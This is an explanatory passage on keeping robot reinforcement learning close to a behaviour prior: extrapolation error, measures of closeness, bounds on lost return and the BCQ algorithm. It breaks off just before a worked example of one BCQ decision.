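# Keeping reinforcement learning close to a behaviour prior: bounded action edits, conservatism and the cost in exploration

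## Policies, value estimates and the behaviour a learner starts from

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns from rewards how to act over a sequence of steps. At each step the agent takes an action, its surroundings (the environment) change, and it receives a number (the reward) that scores the result. Over many rounds it shifts towards the actions that led to higher scores. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) say in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* that learning from scratch takes millions of steps even for relatively simple tasks. On a physical robot that is slow, and things break. So engineers often start with existing behaviour, called the behaviour prior, which can be a dataset of recorded actions or a pretrained policy, and keep the agent close to it during learning. This reduces the risk of absurd actions but also makes the agent less likely to find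 better behaviour.

### States, rewards and the critic

As an example, a robot arm has to pull a block back across a table by reaching round it, on the left or the right, and pushing from behind. Many times a second, the control software reads camera images and joint angles, which together make up the state *s*, and outputs an action *a*. Here an action is seven numbers between −1 and 1, six to move and turn the hand and one for the gripper. For sideways movement, −1 means full speed to the left and 1 means full speed to the right. After each action, the environment returns a reward *r* (say 1 when the block reaches its target and 0 otherwise) and a new state *s′*.

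The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less. A reward *k* steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is a number just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.90 if it arrives in 10 steps and about 0.37 if it arrives in 100.

A policy, π, is a rule that maps states to actions. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability and samples an action accordingly. The critic, *Q*(*s*, *a*), is a learned estimate of the return after taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on.

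One could train the critic by waiting for each attempt to end and adding up the rewards. Temporal-difference learning doesn't wait. It uses the critic's own estimate one step later, and moves *Q*(*s*, *a*) towards the target

*r* + γ*Q*(*s′*, *a′*),

where *a′* is the action the current policy would take in the new state. Suppose the critic puts the arm's present move at 0.70, the move earns no reward, and the critic puts the next move at 0.80. The target is 0 + 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792, so training nudges the 0.70 upwards. This is efficient, but every estimate now leans on another estimate, and as Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, show, the errors can accumulate. There is a further catch in *a′*. The reward and the new state come from experience, but *a′* comes from the policy, and if the data hold nothing like it the critic's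 number for it is a guess (the resulting mistake is extrapolation error).

An actor-critic method trains the policy, or actor, alongside the critic. The actor controls the arm for a while, and the software saves each step as a record (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*) in a large replay buffer. The algorithm then draws a random batch from the buffer, moves the critic towards its targets, and adjusts the actor so that its actions get higher estimates from the critic. For example, if *Q* rises as the sideways speed goes from 0.2 to 0.3, the update increases the speed the actor outputs. The updated actor then controls the arm, and the loop repeats. Rewards affect the actor only through the critic, so errors in the critic's estimates lead to errors in the actor.

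Many of the methods that keep a learner near a prior build on two actor-critic algorithms, TD3 and SAC. Fujimoto and colleagues introduced TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), which trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the target, because an actor trained to maximise estimated value tends to choose actions whose value is overestimated. TD3 also updates the actor less often than the critics, so that the estimates have time to settle. Haarnoja and colleagues introduced SAC (soft actor-critic), which adds to the reward a weight α times the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over actions. This bonus keeps the agent trying alternatives, and as α shrinks to zero, the objective approaches the ordinary one.

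### Where the data come from

The behaviour policy, μ, is whatever produced the recorded data: a person, a hand-written controller, a partly trained agent, or a mixture of these. Treating μ as a rule that gives each action a probability in each state is an idealisation. In some maze-navigation datasets from *D4RL*, a widely used benchmark (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), the controller stores which waypoints it has passed, so no rule based on the current state alone can reproduce its behaviour exactly.

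The simplest use of such data is behaviour cloning, which is supervised training of a policy to reproduce the recorded actions. It ignores rewards. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto and Gu, 2021) notes that the result depends heavily on the performance of the process that collected the data.

Reinforcement learning can try to improve on the behaviour it starts from. In online learning, the agent keeps acting and collecting new experience. In offline learning, it has only a fixed dataset. If the critic overestimates the value of an action, such as a robot arm lunging to the left, the arm can't try the lunge during training and reveal the error. Offline-to-online learning trains on the fixed dataset first and then continues with new interaction, so the arm can discover the error, but only by making the lunge.

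### How robot policies produce actions

In robotics the prior is often a large pretrained policy, which usually generates its actions from noise. To train a diffusion policy, the algorithm adds noise to recorded actions and teaches a network to predict that noise. To produce an action, the policy starts from random numbers and subtracts the network's predicted noise step by step. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used 100 such steps in training and 10 on the real robot, where the 10 steps took a tenth of a second.

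A flow policy instead learns a velocity that carries random noise to an action. Training draws a straight line from random noise *z* to a recorded action *a*, and the network learns to output the velocity along that line, *a* − *z*, from any point on it. To act, the policy starts from fresh noise and follows the learned velocity for a few steps. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), whose policy draws on a vision-language model with 552 billion parameters, uses four steps. Once trained, a flow policy is a fixed function of the observation and the starting noise, so a later learner can steer it by choosing the noise as well as by editing the action.

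The usual reason for this approach is that people do the same task in several ways. Some demonstrators move the hand round the block on the left and others on the right, and a network that minimises squared error on both will output the average, which goes straight into the block. On a task of this kind, Chi and colleagues found that their policy learned both routes and committed to one in each attempt. Across 15 tasks, it beat earlier methods by 46.9% on average.

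That explanation now looks doubtful, at least on the common benchmarks. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) gave ordinary regression policies the same network architectures as flow policies and compared them on 28 benchmarks. The two performed about equally well, except on a few tasks that need high precision. Replacing a flow policy's random samples with their average lowered success only slightly, from 0.97 to 0.95 on pushing a T-shaped block and from 0.80 to 0.76 on hanging up a tool. Pan and colleagues credit the flow policies' gains to refinement over several separately supervised steps, together with noise during training. There is a good case for using these policies in precise work, but it is much less safe to assume that a pretrained one has kept every way of doing the task that its demonstrators showed.

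Most robot policies also predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions from a single observation, and execute all or part of it before taking a new observation. On one benchmark, ScaleVLA predicts 16 actions and executes eight. One reason for chunking is speed. Large models are slow (ScaleVLA takes 216 milliseconds per chunk in one simulated kitchen), and a chunk lets one model call cover many control steps, as the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) explains. The other reason is that chunks work better. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) measured success rates of 89.2% with chunks and 68.9% without on a suite of 90 simulated tasks, and 75.2% with chunks and 28.0% without on hanging up a tool.

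*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) argued that predicting actions in chunks requires fewer decisions, which leaves fewer chances for errors to compound, and that chunks can capture the pauses in human demonstrations. Lazzati and colleagues confirm the argument about pauses but not the one about compounding errors. On the 90 tasks, a policy that made a new decision at every step, using an observation from several steps earlier, did at least as well as chunking. On other tasks chunking still did better, which Lazzati and colleagues attribute to an effect like averaging over many predictors.

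When a pretrained policy outputs actions in chunks, a learner that must stay near it has more numbers to keep close. A chunk of 16 actions with seven numbers each contains 112 numbers. *Beyond Noise Steering* (2026) points out that pretrained policies still need adapting when the new surroundings differ from the training data, so some further learning is usually necessary.

### Four meanings of "near"

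The most literal version is a box around the prior's action. If the prior proposes a sideways speed of 0.80 and the edit bound β is 0.1, the learner can choose any speed from 0.70 to 0.90, but not 0.95, however good the critic's estimate for 0.95 is. The same bound applies separately to each of the other six dimensions.

The squared distance (π(*s*) − *a*)² penalises departures from *a* but doesn't forbid them. A difference of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.01, a difference of 1 gives 1, and the largest possible difference, from −1 to 1, gives 4 per dimension. Because the penalty is weighed against the critic's estimate, a high enough estimate can outweigh it.

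KL divergence compares probabilities, and it has a direction. Written out for one state,

*D*(π‖μ) = Σ π(*a*|*s*) log [π(*a*|*s*) / μ(*a*|*s*)],

where the sum runs over actions. It averages over what the learner does. An action that the learner takes often and the behaviour policy almost never took makes it large, and an action that the behaviour policy never took makes it infinite. Dropping some of the old actions costs little. The reverse, *D*(μ‖π), averages over what the behaviour policy did, so it becomes infinite as soon as the learner gives up any recorded action entirely. Behaviour cloning by maximum likelihood minimises this reverse form, which is why a clone tries to cover everything in its data.

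Shared support is the loosest of the four. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) let the learner use, in any proportions, the actions to which the behaviour policy gave a probability of at least some small ε. They argue that if the behaviour policy acted almost at random, a learner that must match its probabilities will also act almost at random, even when the data contain everything needed to learn the task well. Under a support constraint, the learner can choose only the good actions.

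These measures can give very different results. Suppose that when the hand reaches the block, the recorded sideways speed is −0.8 in 49% of cases, 0.8 in 49%, and 0 in the remaining 2%, where the operator slipped and hit the block. We can compare a policy that always goes right with one that always goes straight ahead.

| Measure | Always right (0.8) | Always straight (0) |
|---|---|---|
| Box of β = 0.1 around a proposed 0.8 | inside | outside |
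| Average squared distance to the recorded actions | 1.27 | 0.63 |
| *D*(π‖μ) | 0.71 | 3.91 |
| *D*(μ‖π) | infinite | infinite |
| Support, with ε = 0.05 | inside | outside |

The policy that hits the block is half as far from the data as the policy that takes the action operators chose half the time, if distance is measured by squared distance, but more than five times as far if it is measured by *D*(π‖μ). The position of the box depends on which action the prior proposes. If the prior had proposed −0.8, both policies would fall outside the box.

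The choice of distance seems to matter most when the data mix different ways of acting. *BRAC+* (2021) reports a case much like the one in the table. On two simulated walking tasks whose data mix two behaviour policies, it compared KL divergence with maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that needs only samples from the policies being compared. Maximum mean discrepancy put a low penalty on actions outside the data, and the learner failed to improve on behaviour cloning. With KL divergence it did far better. On data from a single policy the gap was slight. Fujimoto and Gu, however, see no fundamental reason why minimising one distance should be better than minimising another, and *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats the measure as interchangeable.

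### A fixed prior or the previous update

Some well-known algorithms also keep a policy near a reference, but the reference is the previous policy, so it changes with each update. TRPO (trust region policy optimisation, 2015) caps the KL divergence between each new policy and the one before it. PPO (proximal policy optimisation, 2017) gets a similar effect by removing the gain from changing an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one update. Both limit the size of the update because their estimates hold only near the current policy, and one large step can ruin the policy. *Error Controlled Actor-Critic* (2021) also limits the KL divergence between consecutive policies, but does so to reduce the critic's error.

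Small updates can still add up to a large change. If each update may change the arm's sideways speed by at most 0.01, then 100 updates can move it by 1, half of the whole range, without breaking the limit. A learner that must stay within 0.1 of a fixed prior can't move further from it than that, however long it trains. Only a limit measured from a fixed prior keeps the learner close to it. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a general overview, also separates the two kinds of limit, listing TRPO and PPO under policy improvement and policy constraints under offline learning. An algorithm can use both.

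### The D4RL score

Much of the evidence on offline methods comes as scores on D4RL, which pairs fixed datasets, typically of a million steps, with simulators in which researchers test the finished policy. Raw returns differ wildly between tasks, so Fu and colleagues rescale them:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return).

Scores are scaled linearly so that an agent that picks actions uniformly at random scores 0 and an expert scores 100. If the random agent's return is 200 and the expert's is 3,200, a policy with a return of 1,700 scores 50.

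The "expert" that defines a score of 100 varies by task, so ten points do not represent the same difference in performance on every task. For the simulated walking and hopping robots, the expert is a trained SAC agent. For a dexterous simulated hand, it is a policy that was cloned from human demonstrations and then improved by reinforcement learning. For AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze and earns a reward only on arrival, 100 is an estimate of the highest possible score. *GoldenStart* (2026) uses AntMaze for most of its D4RL experiments.

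The walking and hopping datasets are named for the quality of the policies that produced them. "Random" data come from an untrained policy and "medium" data from a partly trained one. "Medium-replay" data are everything stored in the replay buffer by the time training reached the medium level, and "medium-expert" data are an equal mix of expert and weaker data. Scores can fall below 0 or above 100. In the results that Fujimoto and Gu collected, one method scores 112.2 on a hopping task, somewhat better than the SAC agent whose performance defines 100, and another scores −0.3 on a walking task, slightly worse than moving at random.

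## Why unconstrained learning drifts away from its data

An offline learner with no constraint can end up far worse than the policy that recorded its data. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, put this down to extrapolation error, the critic's wrong guesses about actions missing from the data. (Their paper also introduced BCQ, an early algorithm for preventing this.)

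### How one wrong estimate spreads

Suppose every recording of the block task has two steps. The arm first reaches round the block and gets no reward. It then pushes the block to the target, gets a reward of 1, and the attempt ends. With γ = 0.99, the push has a value of 1 and the reach has a value of 0.99. A critic trained on these recordings soon learns both values accurately.

In the recordings, the arm never lunges at the second step. A lunge would knock the block off the table, so its true value is 0. But the critic is a neural network, which outputs a number for any action, and its output for the lunge depends on what it has learned about other actions. Suppose that output is always 10% higher than the output for the reach, so it starts at 1.1 × 0.99 = 1.089.

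Since 1.089 is more than 1, the actor switches from pushing to lunging. The next target for the reach then uses the lunge's value, which gives 0 + 0.99 × 1.089 = 1.078. This target is more than any attempt can earn, and it raises an estimate for the reach that was already correct. As the estimate for the reach goes up, so does the estimate for the lunge, and the next round starts from these higher estimates.

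| Round | Estimate for the lunge (true value 0) | New estimate for the reach (true value 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.29 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 2.35 | 2.32 |
| 50 | 71.0 | 70.3 |

Each round multiplies both estimates by 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.089, so they grow without limit. This growth depends on the link between them. If the estimate for the lunge had stayed at 1.089 whatever happened to the reach, the estimate for the reach would have stopped at 1.078, which is wrong but harmless by comparison.

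The critic's guesses don't have to be too high on average for this to happen, because the actor seeks out the overestimates.

If the arm could act during training, it would lunge, drop the block and earn nothing. Once that failure was in the replay buffer, further updates would lower the lunge's estimated value towards 0, and the estimate for the reach would fall back to 0.99. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimates may be useful online, because they lead the agent to try actions it knows little about. Underestimates are harder to correct, since the actor avoids those actions unless it explores. In offline training the arm can't try the lunge, so no record of its failure is added to the data.

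The problem also arises without neural networks. Fujimoto and colleagues give a toy example with an older method, which values an action by averaging over recorded uses of the same action in similar states. There are two states and two actions, and the only reward is 1 for taking action *a*₁ in state *s*₀. The data record the best behaviour, which is to alternate between *a*₁ in *s*₀ and *a*₀ in *s*₁. At γ = 0.99 the method learns the correct values for both recorded pairs, about 50.25 and 49.75. But each action appears in only one state in the data, so the method gives *a*₁ the value 50.25 in both states and *a*₀ the value 49.75 in both. The resulting policy takes *a*₁ in both states, although *a*₀ is the best action in *s*₁.

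### Absent data, model bias and training mismatch

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup name three causes of extrapolation error. The lunge is an example of one of them, absent data. When the dataset contains nothing similar, the estimate can be arbitrarily bad.

Model bias arises when an action can have different outcomes and the dataset includes the action but misrepresents how often each outcome occurs. Suppose a certain push slips one time in ten, and the dataset holds three examples of it, all successful. The critic averages over the recorded outcomes, so it will value the push as if it always worked.

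With training mismatch, the dataset contains the relevant records, but they have little influence on the critic. Training samples records uniformly, so the critic fits common actions closely and rare ones loosely. If an action makes up 2% of the records in some state and the new policy always takes it, the policy relies on an estimate that training did little to make accurate. Giving such records more weight could help, but only where they exist.

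### The three Hopper experiments

To measure this damage, Fujimoto and colleagues trained agents with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), the actor-critic algorithm that TD3 refines, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In each experiment, one agent produced the data, and a second agent, starting from random weights, learned from those data without controlling the robot during training.

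In the "final buffer" experiment, the first agent trained for a million steps with heavy Gaussian noise (0.5) on its actions to make the data varied, and the second then learned from everything the first had stored. In the "concurrent" experiment, the two agents trained side by side for a million steps. The first controlled the robot, with lighter noise (0.1), and both learned from the same buffer as it filled. In the "imitation" experiment, a trained agent acted as an expert and recorded a million steps for the second to learn from.

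The second agent did much worse than the first in all three. With the final buffer, its value estimates were highly unstable despite the large and varied dataset. With the expert's data, which contain almost only good actions, it quickly moved to actions the expert would not have taken, its estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. Good data may even make the problem worse, since they include few examples of what happens after a bad action.

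The most surprising result comes from the concurrent experiment. Both agents used the same algorithm and trained on identical data, yet the second performed much worse than the first in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable. The agents started from different random weights, and only the first acted in the environment, where it could test its mistaken estimates. Each experiment used only five random seeds, but a gap this large in every trial is unlikely to be due to chance.

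DDPG can sometimes learn from other agents' data. On two much smaller tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm, it learned from only 5,000 steps of completely random behaviour. Random actions can cover most of what is possible in tasks that small.

### The same failure in Atari games

A robot's actions vary continuously, so no dataset can contain them all. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) show that learning from a fixed dataset also goes wrong in Atari games, which have only a handful of possible actions. They had a partly trained DQN agent (deep Q-network, which has no separate actor and takes the action with the highest estimate) record 10 million steps in each of nine games, then trained several algorithms on the recordings. Standard algorithms such as DQN generally played worse than the agent that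 made the recordings, even with the noise in that agent's actions. Drops in performance tended to coincide with diverging value estimates.

Earlier work by Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi seemed to show the opposite, because the same kind of algorithm, trained offline on Atari games, did about as well as an online agent. But their dataset was the whole training history of a DQN agent, 50 million steps from a policy that kept changing. Data from a single policy has far more gaps and is more common in practice.

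Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the concurrent experiment on 57 Atari games. They were inspired by a 1963 psychology experiment in which two young animals saw the same things, but only the one that controlled its own movements developed adequate vision. Similarly, the passive Atari agent generally failed to learn properly from data that were good enough for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average.

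Ostrovski and colleagues then tested how much of this comes from copying wrong estimates into targets, the step that made the numbers explode in the block example. They gave the passive agent the active agent's targets, so both trained on the same data towards the same targets. The passive agent stopped overestimating relative to the active one, but it still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games.

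In a second test, Ostrovski and colleagues made an exact copy of a trained agent, froze the original, and let the copy keep learning from games that the original played. The copy started near its best and was learning from its own style of play, but its performance still fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. It fell just as badly when they trained the critic only on observed returns, with none of its own estimates in the targets.

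Bad value estimates for rare actions are enough to cause the failure if the policy picks the action with the highest estimate, as in the two-state toy example. Copying errors amplifies the failure but doesn't cause it. This suggests a method that only keeps the value estimates from exploding may still produce a poor policy.

Further training on the same data made the passive agent worse. More random play by the active agent helped. A larger buffer also helped, but mostly by delaying the decline. When 10–20% of the training data came from the passive agent's own play, the gap between the two agents shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared.

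### When staying inside the data removes the error

In a problem with a limited number of states and actions, the critic can be a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair, so updating one entry doesn't change the others. For this case, the BCQ paper proves what can and can't be learned from a fixed dataset.

Q-learning always uses the highest-valued next action in its target. Fujimoto and colleagues show that, on a fixed dataset, it converges to the best policy for a different environment. In that environment, the chance of moving from *s* to *s′* after action *a* is the share of the records of (*s*, *a*) that ended in *s′*. Any action without a record ends the attempt at once and gives a reward equal to its initial value in the table. If the lunge has no record and its entry started at 5, its value stays at 5.

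They define the extrapolation error of a policy π at each pair as the difference between its true value and its value in the environment that the data imply:

ε(*s*, *a*) = *Q*^π(*s*, *a*) − *Q*^π_data(*s*, *a*).

This is zero wherever the policy goes, whatever the rewards are, only if the recorded transition frequencies equal the true probabilities at every state-action pair the policy visits. That may take infinitely many records if actions have random outcomes, but one record of each pair is enough if the environment is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result.

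A policy is batch-constrained if every state-action pair it visits is in the dataset. In a deterministic environment, the extrapolation error is zero for all reward functions if and only if the policy is batch-constrained.

Such a policy exists only if the dataset is coherent, meaning that every state a recorded step leads to also has a recorded action, unless the attempt ends there. Complete recordings meet this condition. If someone deletes half the steps at random, the learner can follow the data into a state with no recorded action.

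Batch-constrained Q-learning changes a single detail of ordinary Q-learning, namely that the maximum in the target runs only over actions recorded in *s′*:

*r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*), over *a′* with (*s′*, *a′*) in the data.

With deterministic dynamics and a coherent dataset, batch-constrained Q-learning converges to the best of all batch-constrained policies. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that it will match or beat the behaviour policy from any state in the data. It can do better by combining recordings, for example by joining the first half of one attempt to the second half of another at a state they share. However, the theorem compares it only with policies that stay inside the data, so a behaviour policy could still do better if it has a good move that was never recorded.

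Both assumptions are needed, and determinism is harder to meet. Suppose the data contain a careful push, recorded 100 times with 90 successes, and a risky push, recorded once with one success. The risky push's true success rate is 30%. Batch-constrained Q-learning compares the recorded rates of 0.90 and 1.00 and chooses the risky push, so it succeeds only 30% of the time even though it chose an action in the data. If the behaviour policy that recorded the data made the careful push in 100 cases out of 101, it would succeed about 89% of the time.

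The theorems also depend on the tabular setting, where you can look up whether a state and action are in the data. On a real robot, the camera image and joint angles never repeat exactly, so a network has to estimate what counts as close to the data, and the proofs don't cover that estimate.

### Drift in the states a policy visits

An arm can stay close to the recorded actions and still drift away from the recorded states. If full speed moves the hand a centimetre per step, an edit of 0.1 to the sideways speed shifts it by only a millimetre in one step. Repeated for 50 steps, the same edit puts the hand 5 centimetres from where it would have been, perhaps in a position that never appears in the recordings.

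A standard bound limits how much return a policy can lose this way. It measures the difference between two policies by total variation, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other:

TV = ½ Σ |π(*a*|*s*) − μ(*a*|*s*)|,

where the sum runs over actions and one takes the state where it is largest. A policy that agrees with the behaviour policy except for one different action 1% of the time has a TV of 0.01.

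To derive the bound, imagine that the new policy π controls the arm for the first *k* steps and the behaviour policy μ takes over from there. Letting π make one more decision changes the return by γᵏ times the difference in value between π's choice and μ's choice, with μ in control afterwards. Adding up these changes for every *k* turns μ into π completely. The weights 1, γ, γ², … sum to 1/(1−γ), which gives the identity that Saleh, Ghaffari and colleagues (2022), in *Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization*, take as their starting point:

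*J*(π) − *J*(μ) = 1/(1−γ) × average over the states π visits of Σ [π(*a*|*s*) − μ(*a*|*s*)] *Q*^μ(*s*, *a*).

Here *J* is the expected return from the start. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), moving a share TV of the probability can change the sum by at most TV/(1−γ). Therefore

|*J*(π) − *J*(μ)| ≤ TV/(1−γ)².

At γ = 0.99, returns range from 0 to 100. If two policies have a total variation distance of 0.01 in every state, they agree 99% of the time, yet the bound on the difference between their returns is 0.01 × 100 × 100 = 100. The bound therefore allows one policy to earn the maximum return and the other to earn nothing.

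Part of this is slack in the argument. The bound charges for a disagreement at every step, including steps after the two policies have already gone separate ways. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, removed this double counting from a closely related bound, for errors in a learned model of the environment. Applied to two policies, their argument gives

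|*J*(π) − *J*(μ)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−TV)/(1−γ(1−TV)).

| TV in each state | Simple bound (γ = 0.99) | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50.3 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 91.7 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 |

No general bound can improve on the right-hand column. For example, suppose a task gives a reward of 1 per step until the agent takes one fatal action, and 0 afterwards. The expected return is 100 for a policy that never takes that action, but about 49.7 for one that takes it 1% of the time.

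The bound becomes looser as the task gets longer. A language model writes an answer one token (a short piece of text) at a time, so it can make thousands of decisions per answer. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate the classical bound on the error in the training objective. This bound grows with the square of the answer's length. For an answer of 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token, it is 1,677, when the highest possible reward is 1. They also derive tighter bounds, but the best of these is still 4.1 in their worked example.

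### Why small edits need smooth dynamics

For a robot with a deterministic policy, total variation (TV) can't distinguish a small action edit from a large one. Suppose the base policy always outputs a sideways speed of 0.80 and the edited policy always outputs 0.81. All the probability has moved from one action to another, so the TV is 1, the same as if the edited policy had gone full speed in the opposite direction. Even the tighter bound then allows a loss of 100. KL divergence can't distinguish the two edits either, because it is infinite for both.

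The difference between 0.81 and −1 is one of distance, so Saleh and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which measures both how much probability has to move and how far. For two deterministic policies, it is the ordinary distance between their actions, here 0.01. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the same reason for preferring it when comparing predicted states.

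Distance between actions tells us something about return only if nearby actions lead to similar results. The usual way to write this condition is that changing the action by some distance changes its value by at most *L* times that distance (the value is then "Lipschitz" with constant *L*). An edit of at most β in each of *d* dimensions moves the action by at most β√*d*, and putting this into the identity above gives

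|*J*(π) − *J*(μ)| ≤ *L*β√*d*/(1−γ).

For the seven-dimensional arm with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 26.5 × *L*. The edits can therefore reduce the return by at most about a quarter of its maximum if *L* is 1, but if *L* is 4 the bound exceeds the maximum return of 100 and guarantees nothing. Keeping actions in a box around the prior's action gives a weaker guarantee when the task is less smooth, because *L* is larger.

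Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, connect *L* to stability. In a stable system, the effect of a nudge to the action shrinks over time. After *k* steps, the state is off by at most *C*ρᵏ times the size of the nudge, for some constant *C* and some ρ below 1. If the arm is stable in this sense under a policy whose output changes by at most *L*_π times any change in the state, and the rewards are smooth, then *L* is at most *C*(2 + *L*_π)/(1−ρ). With *C* = 1, ρ = 0.9 and *L*_π = 1, this limit is 30, and at *L* = 30 the bound on return is informative only when β is below about 0.013.

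Stability limits how far the states drift. If the base policy keeps running underneath the edits and steers back after each disturbance, as nothing did for the hand that drifted 5 centimetres, the effect of each edit shrinks over time. With *C* = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the arm never strays from its unedited path by more than ten times the largest edit, however long it runs.

The base policy is often a clone, and a clone of a stable expert may not be stable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in some systems that are stable both by themselves and under the expert, any smooth deterministic policy learned only from the expert's recordings can fail badly. In the worst case, its error when it runs exceeds its error on the recordings by a factor that grows at least as fast as 1.05 to the power of the number of steps, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, that factor is about 130. This happens because the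 recordings are consistent with two possible environments, and a policy that imitates the expert well in one destabilises the other. The result also applies to offline reinforcement learning, because it depends only on the kind of policy that training produces.

This is a worst case. Cloning avoids the problem when the expert's data are sufficiently spread out, and diffusion policies and action chunks did better in a simulation of one such system. Still, the stability of a cloned base policy needs testing.

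Smoothness fails most obviously at contact. A sideways speed of 0.80 might take the hand past the block while 0.72 clips its corner and ruins the attempt, even though both speeds lie within a box of β = 0.1 around 0.80. Theoretical guarantees for deterministic policies tend to exclude such cases by assumption. Saleh and colleagues require smooth transitions and stable dynamics, and *Exploiting the Sign of the Advantage Function to Learn Deterministic Policies* (2019) also assumes that the next state changes smoothly with the action.

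Trained policies can be just as sensitive. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) reports that a cloned policy's reward, measured after every training update, could swing by more than half of the maximum over a short stretch of training, while the cloning loss varied by less than 1% of its range. Good and bad policies were very close together, and their distance from the data indicated almost nothing about which ones were good.

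## BCQ: sampling familiar actions and editing them within a bound

When states consist of camera images and joint angles, a learner can't look up in a table which actions are familiar in its current state. BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning) instead trains a model to generate actions like the recorded ones. At each step, it samples several actions from this model, edits each one slightly, and takes the one with the highest estimated value.

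Researchers still use the original version, which Fujimoto and colleagues published in 2019. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Microgrid Voltage Regulation* (2025), for example, applies it to voltage control in small power grids. EXPO, a more recent method, adapts the design to online learning and uses a pretrained policy to propose actions.

### Proposals, edits and the target

BCQ trains four networks side by side: a generative model, an editing network and two critics.

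The generative model is a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of an encoder and a decoder. During training, the encoder reads a state and the action recorded there, and outputs the mean *m* and spread *σ* of a normal distribution. The algorithm draws a short list of numbers *z* from that distribution, and the decoder turns the state and *z* back into an action *â*. The loss is

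(*â* − *a*)² + *w* × *D*(*N*(*m*, *σ*)‖*N*(0, 1)).

The squared error trains the decoder to reproduce the recorded action *a*. The KL divergence, with weight *w*, keeps the distribution of *z* close to a standard normal. BCQ can therefore generate an action by skipping the encoder and giving the decoder random numbers from that normal.

For a seven-dimensional arm, *z* has 14 numbers and *w* is 1/28. BCQ also clips each number in *z* to between −0.5 and 0.5 when generating actions, to keep the decoder's output close to actions in its training data. About 62% of draws from a standard normal fall outside that range, so most of the numbers are set to one of the limits.

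The editing network, ξ, takes the state and a proposed action and outputs a correction, which the paper calls a perturbation. Its last layer squashes each output to between −1 and 1 and multiplies it by β, so no edit can exceed the bound. Training adjusts ξ to raise *Q*₁(*s*, *a* + ξ(*s*, *a*)), the first critic's estimate for the edited action. The edits therefore depend on the critic, unlike the proposals, which depend only on the data.

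To act, BCQ draws *n* proposals *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and takes

π(*s*) = the edited action *a*ᵢ + ξ(*s*, *a*ᵢ) with the highest *Q*₁.

It does the same in the new state *s′* to compute the critics' target. Writing *ã*ᵢ for the edited proposals there, the target for both critics is

*r* + γ maxᵢ [λ min(*Q*₁, *Q*₂) + (1 − λ) max(*Q*₁, *Q*₂)], with both critics evaluated at (*s′*, *ã*ᵢ).

If the two critics value an action at 0.6 and 1.0, a weight of λ = 0.75 on the lower estimate gives 0.7. The critics' estimates tend to differ more where there is little training data, so favouring the lower one discourages actions that lead to unfamiliar states. With λ = 1, this is the rule from TD3. As is usual in deep reinforcement learning, slowly updated copies of the networks in training compute the target.

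The supplement to the BCQ paper gives *n* = 10 and λ = 0.75. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) states that BCQ's reported results used an edit bound of β = 0.05. The open-source library d3rlpy uses the same β and λ by default but draws 100 proposals instead of 10.

The edits reduce the number of actions BCQ needs to sample. Suppose the generative model spreads its proposals evenly over a width of 0.2 in each of the arm's seven dimensions, the best action is at the centre, and anything within 0.05 of it in every dimension is good enough. A proposal has a one-in-two chance of being close enough in each dimension, so only one in 128 is good enough without an edit. But every proposal is within 0.1 of the best action in each dimension, so an edit of up to 0.05 per dimension can bring any of them close enough. The edits only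 help if the critic's estimates are accurate enough to give the right direction.

### One decision with numbers

Suppose the hand in the block task has reached the block and BCQ has to choose a sideways speed, with *n* = 3 and β = 0.05. The generative model proposes −0.78 (round the left side), 0.03 (into the block, like the operators' occasional slips) and 0.80 (round the right side). The table compares the results with an accurate critic and a faulty one.

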